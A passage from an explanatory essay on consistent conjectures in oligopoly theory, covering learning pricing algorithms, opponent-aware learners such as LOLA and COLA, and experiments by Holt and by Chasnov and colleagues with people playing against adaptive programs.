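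Learning from noisy sales is much slower. After T periods, the mean squared price error is of order T^(-1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the typical error takes about sixteen times as many periods. This rate reflects a compromise over the size of the test price changes. Large changes distort the estimate if demand is curved, because the seller fits a straight line to it, while the effect of small changes is hard to distinguish from random variation in sales. The best compromise is to shrink the changes roughly with the fourth root of the length of the round. The resulting error rate matches the best known for similar procedures that converge to a Nash equilibrium.

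The bias disappears, and prices converge to the Nash equilibrium, in two cases. In the first, every seller sees every rival's price, so the regression can separate the effect of seller 2's price from that of seller 1's, even if the two tend to move together. In the second, a seller's tests, and any rival prices it sees, are uncorrelated with the prices it can't see. Independent random tests achieve this without monitoring rivals.

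Prices can fall below the Nash level when sellers see only some of their rivals. In one of Light and Wang's examples, three small sellers each watch one large seller but not each other, while the large seller watches all of them. The correlation between tests is about 0.45 for a small seller and the large one, and 0.1 for any two small sellers. The large seller's influence alone would produce a correlation of 0.2 between two small sellers. Because the actual correlation is lower, the small sellers' prices tend to move in opposite directions once the large seller's price is accounted for. Each small seller therefore ends up with a conjectured slope of -1/8 for each of the other small sellers.

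### Why the learned slope is usually inconsistent

In the table, the correlation equals the slope of the reaction function only at 0.268, the consistent slope found earlier. With a correlation of 0.5, each seller acts as if raising its own price by one unit would make its rival raise its price by 0.5. If seller 1 permanently raised its current price by one unit, and both kept testing as before, seller 2's estimates would lead it to raise its price by only about 0.29. Learning can therefore lead sellers to a CVE that is not a CCVE, and more data will make their estimates of the slope more precise without removing the bias.

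The learned slope reflects a real pattern in the data, since seller 2's price is higher on average when seller 1 tests its high price. But the prices move together because of a shared schedule, and seller 2 isn't responding to seller 1. Hollway describes a similar mistake, in which firms see outputs move together and assume that one causes the other.

A seller might profit from making its bias consistent. In another of Light and Wang's examples, seller 2 sees seller 1's price, but seller 1 can't see seller 2's. Each seller loses 10 sales for every unit it adds to its own price and gains 9 for every unit the other adds. With a learned slope of 0.4, seller 1 earns about 882, compared with 826 if it saw its rival's price and estimated demand correctly. When the gain is 4 sales instead of 9 and the learned slope is 0.5, the bias lowers seller 1's revenue from 390.6 to 389.4.

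The difference follows the same logic as the earlier game in conjectures. In Light and Wang's formula, seller 1's revenue is highest when its learned slope equals the slope of seller 2's reply, which is 0.45 in the first market and 0.2 in the second. A bias of 0.4 is therefore close to the most profitable value in the first market, while 0.5 is far too large in the second. But a seller would have to know the demand system and its rivals' testing rules to aim for the best value, and Light and Wang argue that sellers generally don't know these. They take the correlation as given, so nothing in their model pushes it towards consistency.

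Prices also exceed the Nash level without collusion in other pricing models. Light and Wang cite a 2025 paper by Lin and Sarıtaç that identifies correlated exploration as one cause, and a 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues in which sellers imitate each other's prices. Both papers study symmetric markets with linear demand.

### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

Sellers in Light and Wang's model acquire their conjectures by accident. Machine learning researchers have also built conjectures into algorithms on purpose, so that each learner considers how the other is learning.

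*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, the best-known early method. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy by a small step in the direction that would improve its result if the opponent's strategy stayed the same. A LOLA learner assumes its opponent learns this way, works out the opponent's next step, and adjusts its own strategy to do well after that step. It also accounts for how its own adjustment will change the opponent's step. A Stackelberg leader makes a similar calculation, but for a final action instead of one step of learning.

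In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains in a single round by defecting. Ordinary learners usually end up defecting, while two LOLA learners can learn tit-for-tat, in which each cooperates as long as the other does. But each LOLA learner wrongly predicts the other's step as if the other were an ordinary learner. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) try to remove this inconsistency.

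They call two learning rules consistent if each rule is the right response to the other rule's actual step. If L1 is player 1's loss, θ1 and θ2 are the players' current strategies, and α is the step size, player 1's step f1 must satisfy

f1 = -α · ∂/∂θ1 L1(θ1, θ2 + f2(θ1, θ2)),

and player 2's step f2 must satisfy the matching equation. Bresnahan's condition concerns how a player's chosen action responds near an equilibrium. This one concerns the next learning step, and it has to hold wherever the learners currently are.

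One way to look for such rules is to start with ordinary learners, then have each player anticipate the other's step, then anticipate that anticipation, and so on, much as the two firms revised their conjectures earlier. This can fail even in a quadratic game. In the Tandem game, player 1's loss is (x + y)² - 2x and player 2's is (x + y)² - 2y. Ordinary learners stop moving once x + y = 1. From such a point, with a step size of 1, learners who anticipate one level ahead each move by 4. With two levels they move by 12, and with three by 28, so the sequence never converges.

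Willi and colleagues instead train neural networks to satisfy the two equations directly, which works in this game even at that step size. They also prove that consistent rules need not be unique and that they can still move learners away from stable resting points, a problem earlier researchers had blamed on LOLA's inconsistency.

In *Opponent Anticipation via Conjectural Variations*, Chasnov, Fiez and Ratliff make the connection to economics explicit. Their learners form conjectures about each other's learning processes and can settle at a kind of conjectural variations equilibrium. In a zero-sum test game, one version of the method led to a more equal outcome than ordinary simultaneous learning.

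More recent work has moved away from whether conjectures are consistent. According to Morri and colleagues, Duque and colleagues (2025) show that opponent-modelling algorithms reduce to a common rule that aligns the agents. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) aims to use data from past play to exploit an opponent's mistakes in games with hidden information.

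### Conjectures chosen by a coordinator

The method that Morri and colleagues themselves propose in their paper on conjecture design involves no learning. A coordinator picks the outcome it wants, such as the one with the highest total payoff, and gives each player a conjecture that makes the action leading to that outcome the player's best choice. The earlier example of two people persuaded to take K/4 each from a common stock is one application.

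The method works because almost any outcome is a CVE for some conjectures. The coordinator gives each player a straight-line conjecture, choosing the slope to satisfy the player's first-order condition at the target and the level to make the line pass through the other player's target action. To get the two sellers to charge 4.50, for example, it would give each a slope of about 0.78. Each player then solves an ordinary optimization problem without having to track what the others are doing.

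This design no longer requires the slope to match the other player's reaction function, which makes an equilibrium much easier to find. Morri and colleagues contrast their short existence proof with the coupled equations that Calderone and colleagues had to solve. However, two of the proof's assumptions conflict when conjectures are straight lines. One confines the lines' slopes and levels to a bounded set, and the other requires that set to contain every possible slope. The method can still work in a particular game, such as the one with two sellers, because one can check the target directly.

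Dropping the slope requirement also leaves the players with beliefs that they could discover are false. If the coordinator told both sellers to expect a slope of 1, each would charge 5. A seller that ran independent price tests would learn that it loses 2 sales, not 1, for each unit it adds to its price. It could earn 28.1 by cutting its price to 3.75 while its rival stayed at 5.

In a less centralized version, the coordinator tells each player only what payoff to aim for, and the player finds an action and a conjecture that would produce it. In simulations of a coordination game with up to 50 players, this version gave the best results in the largest groups. But Morri and colleagues' proof that players reach the intended outcome covers only the centralized version. The outcome is harder to guarantee in the less centralized one because more than one pair of action and conjecture can produce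 the same target payoff. In the example of the two sellers, a seller told to aim for 25 could charge 5 and expect its rival to match its price, or charge 3.54 and expect its rival to charge 4.14 regardless. If both did the latter, each would earn only 22.9.

Morri and colleagues also describe a game in which correct predictions of the other's action aren't enough. Player 1 wants the product x1x2 to be high, player 2 wants it to be low, and the only Nash equilibrium is at zero for both. If player 1 expects x2 = x1, its expected payoff is x1², so zero is its worst choice. If it expects x2 = -x1, zero is its best choice. They report that requiring correct slopes fixes this by selecting -1 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Under Bresnahan's condition, though, any two slopes whose product is -1 are consistent, so the second-order test is needed to rule out the bad pair of 1 for player 1 and -1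 for player 2.

### Leaders that learn before they play

In their 2025 paper on conjectural Stackelberg games, Morri and colleagues study several leaders who move at the same time and a follower who sees their choices. The leaders hold conjectures about each other as well as about the follower. In a conjectural Stackelberg equilibrium, each leader does the best it can given its conjectures, and the follower plays its best response. Consistency, which requires the conjectures to be right, is an optional refinement because consistent equilibria are hard to guarantee.

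Morri and colleagues state that every ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium meets the refined definition. This is plausible when there is one leader. When there are several leaders, it conflicts with Julien and colleagues' finding that leaders are normally wrong to expect no reply from each other.

The learning algorithm first draws random actions for all the players, calculates each player's best response with noise added, and fits each leader's conjectures to the results. It then holds the conjectures fixed while the leaders adjust their actions step by step to improve their expected payoffs. Under standard technical assumptions, the actions converge to a local equilibrium for those conjectures.

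Morri and colleagues also apply the procedure to simultaneous games such as Olsder's, where both players did better than at the Nash equilibrium. If the two sellers used it with straight-line conjectures, each would learn the other's best-response function, which has a slope of 0.25. Each would then charge the Stackelberg leader's price of 3.57 and expect its rival to charge 3.39, but the rival would also charge 3.57, as in the double leadership described earlier. To reach a CCVE, the sellers would have to retrain on each other's new behaviour until their conjectures stopped changing.

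## What do people do in experiments?

Consistent conjectures first looked promising as a description of real behaviour because of an experiment designed for another purpose. In 1968 Trenery Dolbear, Lester Lave and colleagues had pairs of students set prices for similar but not identical goods. Each student had a table showing the profit from every combination of prices. The students chose prices 15 times, without talking to each other or knowing when the experiment would end. The Nash price was 17 or 18 (rounding profits to whole cents made both an equilibrium), and a price of 23 would have maximized joint profit. In periods 8 to 12, the 12 pairs charged 19.5 on average. Dolbear and colleagues saw this as tacit collusion, meaning cooperation without an agreement. Holt calculated that the CCVE price for the same market was 19.2.

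Holt didn't regard this as a proper test. The students could choose only whole numbers, so none could charge 19.2, which was close to the Nash price anyway. The table also used the word "competitors", which may have suggested how to behave. Holt had made a similar mistake in a pilot experiment, where a receipt form mentioned an "oligopoly game". One student remembered from a textbook that oligopolists collude, and said the phrase "gave it away". That student's pair was the only one of four to reach the collusive outputs in the first market. Holt discarded the pilot's data.

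Also, even with better wording, an average of 19.5 could come from either consistent conjectures or collusion, because both raise prices above the Nash level when firms set prices. When firms choose quantities, the two usually move output in opposite directions from the Nash level.

### Quantity-setting markets before Holt

Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel had run quantity-setting experiments of this kind by 1963. Their sellers offered identical goods at a constant average cost, so the consistent slope is -1 and the CCVE price equals cost. The table compares the predictions with total output in the 21st period in the markets where subjects had full information about profits.

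| Markets | Collusion | Nash | CCVE | Median observed | Range observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 with two sellers | 30 | 40 or 44 | 60 | 40 | 25 to 60 |
| 11 with three sellers | 30 | 45 or 48 | 60 | 58 | 40 to 70 |

With two sellers, the results spread fairly evenly from collusion to the CCVE, with the median at the Nash output. Holt argues that the design made the CCVE unlikely in these markets. No seller could produce more than 32 units, so if two sellers were producing 30 each and earning nothing, either could cut output to 15 and earn at least 7.5 cents a period, whatever the other did. The instructions also warned that poor choices would bring little or no profit, so subjects may have taken zero profit as a sign that they were doing badly.

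That escape disappears with three sellers, because the other two can produce 64 units between them. Six of the 11 markets ended with a total output of at least 58 units, which left each seller with about two cents a period or less. This is the best evidence for the CCVE in the older experiments, but the CCVE price here is the competitive price, so anything that makes sellers compete fiercely would give the same result. Copying the most profitable seller, for example, would have this effect, as it does in Thijssen's simulations.

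### Holt's test

Holt described his own experiment in a 1982 working paper and published it in 1985. He used the duopoly without production costs from earlier sections, with a price of 12 minus half of total output and profits in cents. He added 45 cents a period to each student's profit so that even a pair who drove the price to zero would earn about $6 an hour, as the recruitment notice had led them to expect.

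| Prediction | Total output | Earnings per student per period |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 12 | 81 cents |
| Nash equilibrium | 16 | 77 cents |
| CCVE | 24 | 45 cents |

Each student could produce from 4 to 22 units. The high maximum removed a safe option that Fouraker and Siegel's design had allowed. With a maximum of 19, a student could have produced 4 units and been sure of at least 47 cents, more than the CCVE pays. With a maximum of 22, the same choice guaranteed only 41 cents.

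The subjects were economics students at the University of Minnesota whose instructors had not taught them oligopoly theory. The two members of a pair sat in different rooms and knew each other only by number. After each period, the experimenters collected their decisions, told each what the other had produced and paid both in cash. From the seventh period on, someone threw a die after each period, and a six ended the market. Twenty-four students took part in a first market, which lasted 13 periods. Sixteen of them then took new partners for a second market, which lasted nine.

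In both markets, the mean and median of total output in the final period were between 14 and 16, and no pair finished above 21. The eight pairs in the second market ended with totals of 12, 14, 14, 15, 16, 16, 18 and 21. In a CVE with equal outputs, a total of 12 corresponds to a conjectured slope of 1, a total of 16 to a slope of zero, and a total of 21 to a slope of about -0.71, so no pair reached the consistent slope of -1.

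Holt compared two hypotheses about the median of such totals. If the median were 24, the consistent prediction, or anything else above 21, the chance of all eight totals falling below it would be about 0.4 per cent. If it were 16, the Nash prediction, the chance of exactly four of the eight falling below it, as they did, would be about 27 per cent. The results should therefore raise the odds someone gives the Nash prediction, relative to the consistent one, by a factor of about 70.

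Some students' decisions also suggest that they expected replies very different from the consistent one. In the first market, student 3 and a partner settled on the collusive output of 6 units each. In the second, student 3 again produced 6, but the new partner kept producing 9. In the fourth period student 3 produced 19, which cut the partner's earnings from 85 cents to 27 and student 3's own from 72 cents to 7. Student 3 then went back to 6, but the partner cut output only to 8. By the last two periods student 3 had given up and was producing 8, and the partner produced 10 in the final period.

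Holt interprets such bursts of output as attempts to punish a rival for not cutting back. A student with a conjecture of -1 would have no reason to try this, because they would expect their partner to fill any gap in supply and keep the price at zero. Student 3 seems to have hoped that the partner would cut output too.

Consistent conjectures don't fit the students' choices even if the students also wanted to beat their partners. Holt checked this by assuming that each student put some negative weight on the partner's profit. The consistent slope is still -1, and the predicted total is still 24.

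### What happens without a second period?

In a market that lasts several periods, a student can respond to what the other did last time. Holt also ran single-period markets, which removed this possibility. Twelve subjects, who had all taken part in other duopoly experiments, played ten of these markets for money, with a different partner every time. The payoff table was the same as before.

The first choices varied widely, but collusion disappeared, and by the seventh market two thirds of the subjects produced 9 units. In the last market, seven of the 12 subjects chose the Nash output of 8, and the highest output was 10, chosen by one subject. If outputs were equal at the CCVE, each subject would have produced 12.

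The popularity of 9 puzzled Holt until he read the subjects' written explanations. Against a partner who produces 8, choosing 9 instead of 8 costs a subject one cent and the partner four. One subject wrote that the small loss "keeps the other firm's profits down", but switched to 8 in the final market. No subject cared only about earning more than the partner, because the choice that maximizes the difference in profits against a partner producing 8 or 9 is 12.

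When subjects could not react to each other, most ended at the output that is best if the other player doesn't react. This is what one would expect from the objection to conjectures in one-shot games.

### How much does Holt's result rule out?

Holt claimed only that the CCVE predicts badly in one simple market. Constant costs in that market put the CCVE and Nash predictions far apart, but they also make the CCVE unusually fragile. A student with the consistent conjecture has no reason to prefer one output to another, and the conjecture isn't evolutionarily stable.

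A market with rising marginal costs would avoid these weaknesses, but it would make the two equilibria harder to distinguish. In the running example, the Nash output is 6 and the CCVE output is 6.63. Subjects who had to choose whole numbers would pick 6 under Nash and probably 6 or 7 under CCVE. A firm at the CCVE could raise its profit by only about 2 per cent by changing its output while its rival's output stayed the same. With such weak incentives, small mistakes or a little collusion could easily hide the difference.

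Holt also points out that the one-in-six chance of a market ending was arbitrary, and he expected even more collusion if it were lower. A longer future makes it more worthwhile to keep a partner's cooperation. In Cabral's repeated version of this market, firms can sustain the cartel output whenever the weight on the next period is at least 1/9, and in Holt's experiment the chance of another period was 5/6. The CCVE has no corresponding quantity, so it makes the same prediction whether the firms will meet once or a hundred times, but Holt's subjects behaved differently in the two cases he tried.

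Friedman, Huck and colleagues later let subjects play a Cournot market for much longer. Quantities had been above the Nash level, but after about 100 periods they fell below it, eventually far into the collusive range. The subjects seem to have switched from imitating their most profitable rival to supporting collusion through punishment and forgiveness. In a quantity-setting market, this takes them further from the CCVE, so Holt's result was probably not due to giving his students too little time.

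### A person against a program

Experimenters can also study conjectures by replacing one player with a computer program. They then know exactly what rule that player uses to reply, and they can change it. In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025, after a 2023 preprint, Chasnov and colleagues did this in three experiments, each with a different group of 20 people.

The participants, recruited online, moved a cursor from side to side. Its position was their action h, from -1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right. A bar on the screen showed their current cost, and their task was to keep it as small as possible. They could not see the machine's action m. The person's cost was

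½h² + (7/30)m² - (1/3)hm + (2/15)h - (22/75)m + 12/125,

and the machine's cost was

½m² + h² - hm.

An earlier section used this game to show that a Nash equilibrium can fail the strict test of consistency. Chasnov and colleagues chose the coefficients so that the equilibria would lie far apart. The costs in the table follow from the two formulas.

| Outcome | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
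|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | -0.2 | -0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| CCVE | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's lowest possible cost | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine's best response was to copy the person (m = h). The program moved the machine's action towards this response by gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that lowers cost. Sixty times a second, the program closed a fixed fraction of the gap between m and h, and the fraction varied between trials. At a fraction of 0.003, closing half the gap takes almost four seconds. At 0.1, it takes about a tenth of a second. At 1, the machine copies the person's action at once, and at 0 it stays at its Nash action of -0.2.

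The machine's speed determines what people learn when they try a new position. Suppose a person moves from -0.2 to 0.2. If the machine stays at -0.2, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.224, and the move looks like a mistake. If the machine follows immediately, the cost falls to 0.080. Similarly, in the two-firm example, a firm would raise its output only if its rival then cut back.

People responded as the theory predicts. When the machine stayed still, their average action was not significantly different from the Nash action and was far from the Stackelberg one. When it copied them at once, the reverse was true, so they acted as Stackelberg leaders even though no one had told them they were leading. At intermediate speeds, their actions moved from the Nash action towards the Stackelberg one as the machine got faster.

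Chasnov and colleagues note that this would not have happened if the people had used gradient descent as the machine did. In this game, a player who always steps in the direction that would lower its cost if the other's action stayed fixed can stop only at the Nash equilibrium, however fast the other player adjusts. The people evidently judged a move by the cost they saw after the machine had reacted.

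Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* by varying the machine's speed and how the screen showed the cost. In a related simulation, Isa (2024) gave the simulated person an action with 64 components and the machine one with 128. Slow machines again moved play towards the Nash equilibrium and fast ones towards the Stackelberg equilibrium.

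People also learn to lead programs in an ordinary duopoly. In *Rage against the machines*, Duersch, Kolb and colleagues had people play a Cournot duopoly over the internet against one of several learning algorithms, without telling them which. Many subjects tried to steer the algorithm to their own advantage, and they could exploit every type except one that imitated.

In Holt's market, a person could steer a program that plays its best response to the person's last output. By holding output at 12, the person would bring the program down to 6 and earn 36 cents before the bonus, compared with 32 at the Nash equilibrium. The same tactic fails against a program that copies whichever firm earned more. If both start at 8 and the person expands to 12, the person earns 24 cents and the program 16, so the program also moves to 12 and the price falls to zero.

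### Ten rounds of revised conjectures

In the first experiment, the machine used no conjecture about how the person would respond. In the second, Chasnov and colleagues programmed the machine to estimate how the person responded to its actions and to adjust its own rule accordingly. Trials came in pairs. In the first trial of each pair, the machine's action was a fixed multiple of the person's, m = Lh. In the second trial, the program added a small constant to this rule. It could then estimate the slope of the person's reaction function by comparing the typical actions in the two trials.

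Suppose L is 1 and the added constant is 0.1. A person who minimizes their cost would move from 0.2 to about 0.183, and the machine's action would go from 0.2 to 0.283. The person's action has fallen by 0.0167 while the machine's has risen by 0.0833, so the estimated slope is -0.2. If s stands for this estimate, the program then changed the slope of its rule to

L = (1 - 2s)/(1 - s).

This is the consistency condition from earlier, applied to the machine's cost. When s is -0.2, the condition gives 1.4/1.2, or about 1.167. The person then faces a steeper rule and replies differently, and the next pair of trials gives a new estimate. The table shows what should happen if the person always finds the best action and the program estimates the slope without error.

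| Pair of trials | Slope of machine's rule | Slope of person's reply | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | -0.2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 1.167 | -0.345 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 1.257 | -0.436 | 0.262 | 0.329 | 0.065 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 1.303 | -0.486 | 0.270 | 0.351 | 0.062 | 0.040 |
| Limit (CCVE) | 1.351 | -0.540 | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |

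The remaining distance roughly halves with each revision, so by the tenth pair the slopes should be almost exactly at their CCVE values.

The participants' behaviour followed this path fairly closely. By the last pair, both players' slopes differed significantly from those at the Stackelberg equilibrium but not from those at the CCVE. The actions also moved towards the CCVE but did not reach it. The preprint's summary reports a significant shift from one equilibrium to the other for slopes but not for actions, but its detailed tests show that the final actions differed significantly from both equilibria. The test statistics imply average final actions of about 0.25 for the person and 0.33 for the machine, roughly two thirds and three quarters of the way to the CCVE.

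In the thesis *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, which covers the same experiments, Chasnov (2024) calls the shift significant in actions as well as slopes. That is fair if it means that the actions moved away from the Stackelberg equilibrium, but they did not reach the CCVE. Chasnov and colleagues also repeated the experiment with another 20 people and non-quadratic cost functions, and again report a shift from the Stackelberg equilibrium to a CCVE.

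### Why did the machine's cost rise?

Modelling the person left the machine worse off, even though each revision made the machine's rule optimal given its latest estimate. In theory, the machine's cost rises from 0.020 to 0.043, and in the experiment the shift also helped the people and hurt the machine.

The first revision raises the machine's cost from 0.0200 to 0.031 because the person doesn't respond as the program predicts. The program's estimate implies that the person will stay on the line h = 0.24 - 0.2m. On that line, the machine's cost is lowest when its action is about 0.227 and the person's is about 0.195, which would reduce the cost slightly, to 0.0195. But the person was on that line only because the machine's rule had a slope of 1. With the steeper rule, the machine's action rises faster as the person moves the cursor to the right. The person benefits from a higher m and therefore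 moves right, to 0.244.

Chasnov's thesis proves that a CCVE is a Nash equilibrium in conjectures, as it was in the duopolies. This means only that neither player can gain by changing their own conjecture while the other's stays the same. In the experiment, the person adapted to each new rule within a trial, so the machine does better if it chooses its rule based on the cost after the person has adapted.

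In the third experiment, the program tried two slightly different slopes, measured the machine's cost with each, and moved towards the one with the lower cost. Over ten rounds this brought play close to the machine's optimum at zero for both players, and the people's costs rose. The slope that reaches this optimum exactly is 5/11, compared with 1.35 at the CCVE. Consistency was therefore a poor way to choose the slope for a machine that could commit to a rule and whose opponent would learn it.

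### Whose conjectures were these?

Subjects had different tasks in Holt's experiment and the second human-machine experiment, which may explain why the results seem to conflict on the CCVE. Holt's students had to form any conjectures on their own, and both members of a pair would have had to expect a slope of -1 and act on it to reach the CCVE. Although they had the profit table and could see each other's past outputs, most finished nearer to the Nash total or to collusion than to the CCVE.

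In the human-machine experiment, the program supplied the machine's conjecture and revised it after each pair of trials. The person only had to choose the best action given the machine's current rule. The results are good evidence that people can do this, even when the rule changes every 40 seconds. Because the program did the revising, the experiment did not test whether two people would revise their conjectures about each other in the same way.

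Chasnov and colleagues suggest that both the humans and the machines formed consistent conjectures about their opponents. But the humans' behavior can be explained without such conjectures. The participants saw neither the machine's action nor its cost. They could find the best position by moving the cursor until the bar was as short as possible, which requires no belief about how another player would reply.

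The experiments also differ in how soon a reply arrives. The machine replied up to 60 times a second, so a person who tried a new position felt the consequences almost at once. Holt's students had to wait a period for any reply, and in the single-period markets none came. An expected reply clearly affected behaviour when people could experience it directly, but when they had to imagine it, they mostly acted as if no reply would come or tried to bring about cooperation.

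Speed alone probably isn't enough to lead two people to a CCVE. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into physical tasks in which two players competed for control while trying to minimize effort. Pairs mostly reached Nash equilibria. When one person played both roles, one with each hand, they found cooperative solutions instead. These games were not designed to separate Nash equilibrium from a CCVE, so they provide little evidence about consistent slopes.

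The game that Chasnov and colleagues designed would suit a direct test with two people. Its equilibria are far apart, unlike those of the running example, and its CCVE has definite actions, unlike the one in Holt's market. Each person could control one action and watch a bar showing their own cost. The experimenter could occasionally shift one player's action slightly and measure the other's response, as the program did. Asking the players beforehand what response they expected would show whether they held conjectures and whether those conjectures were right.
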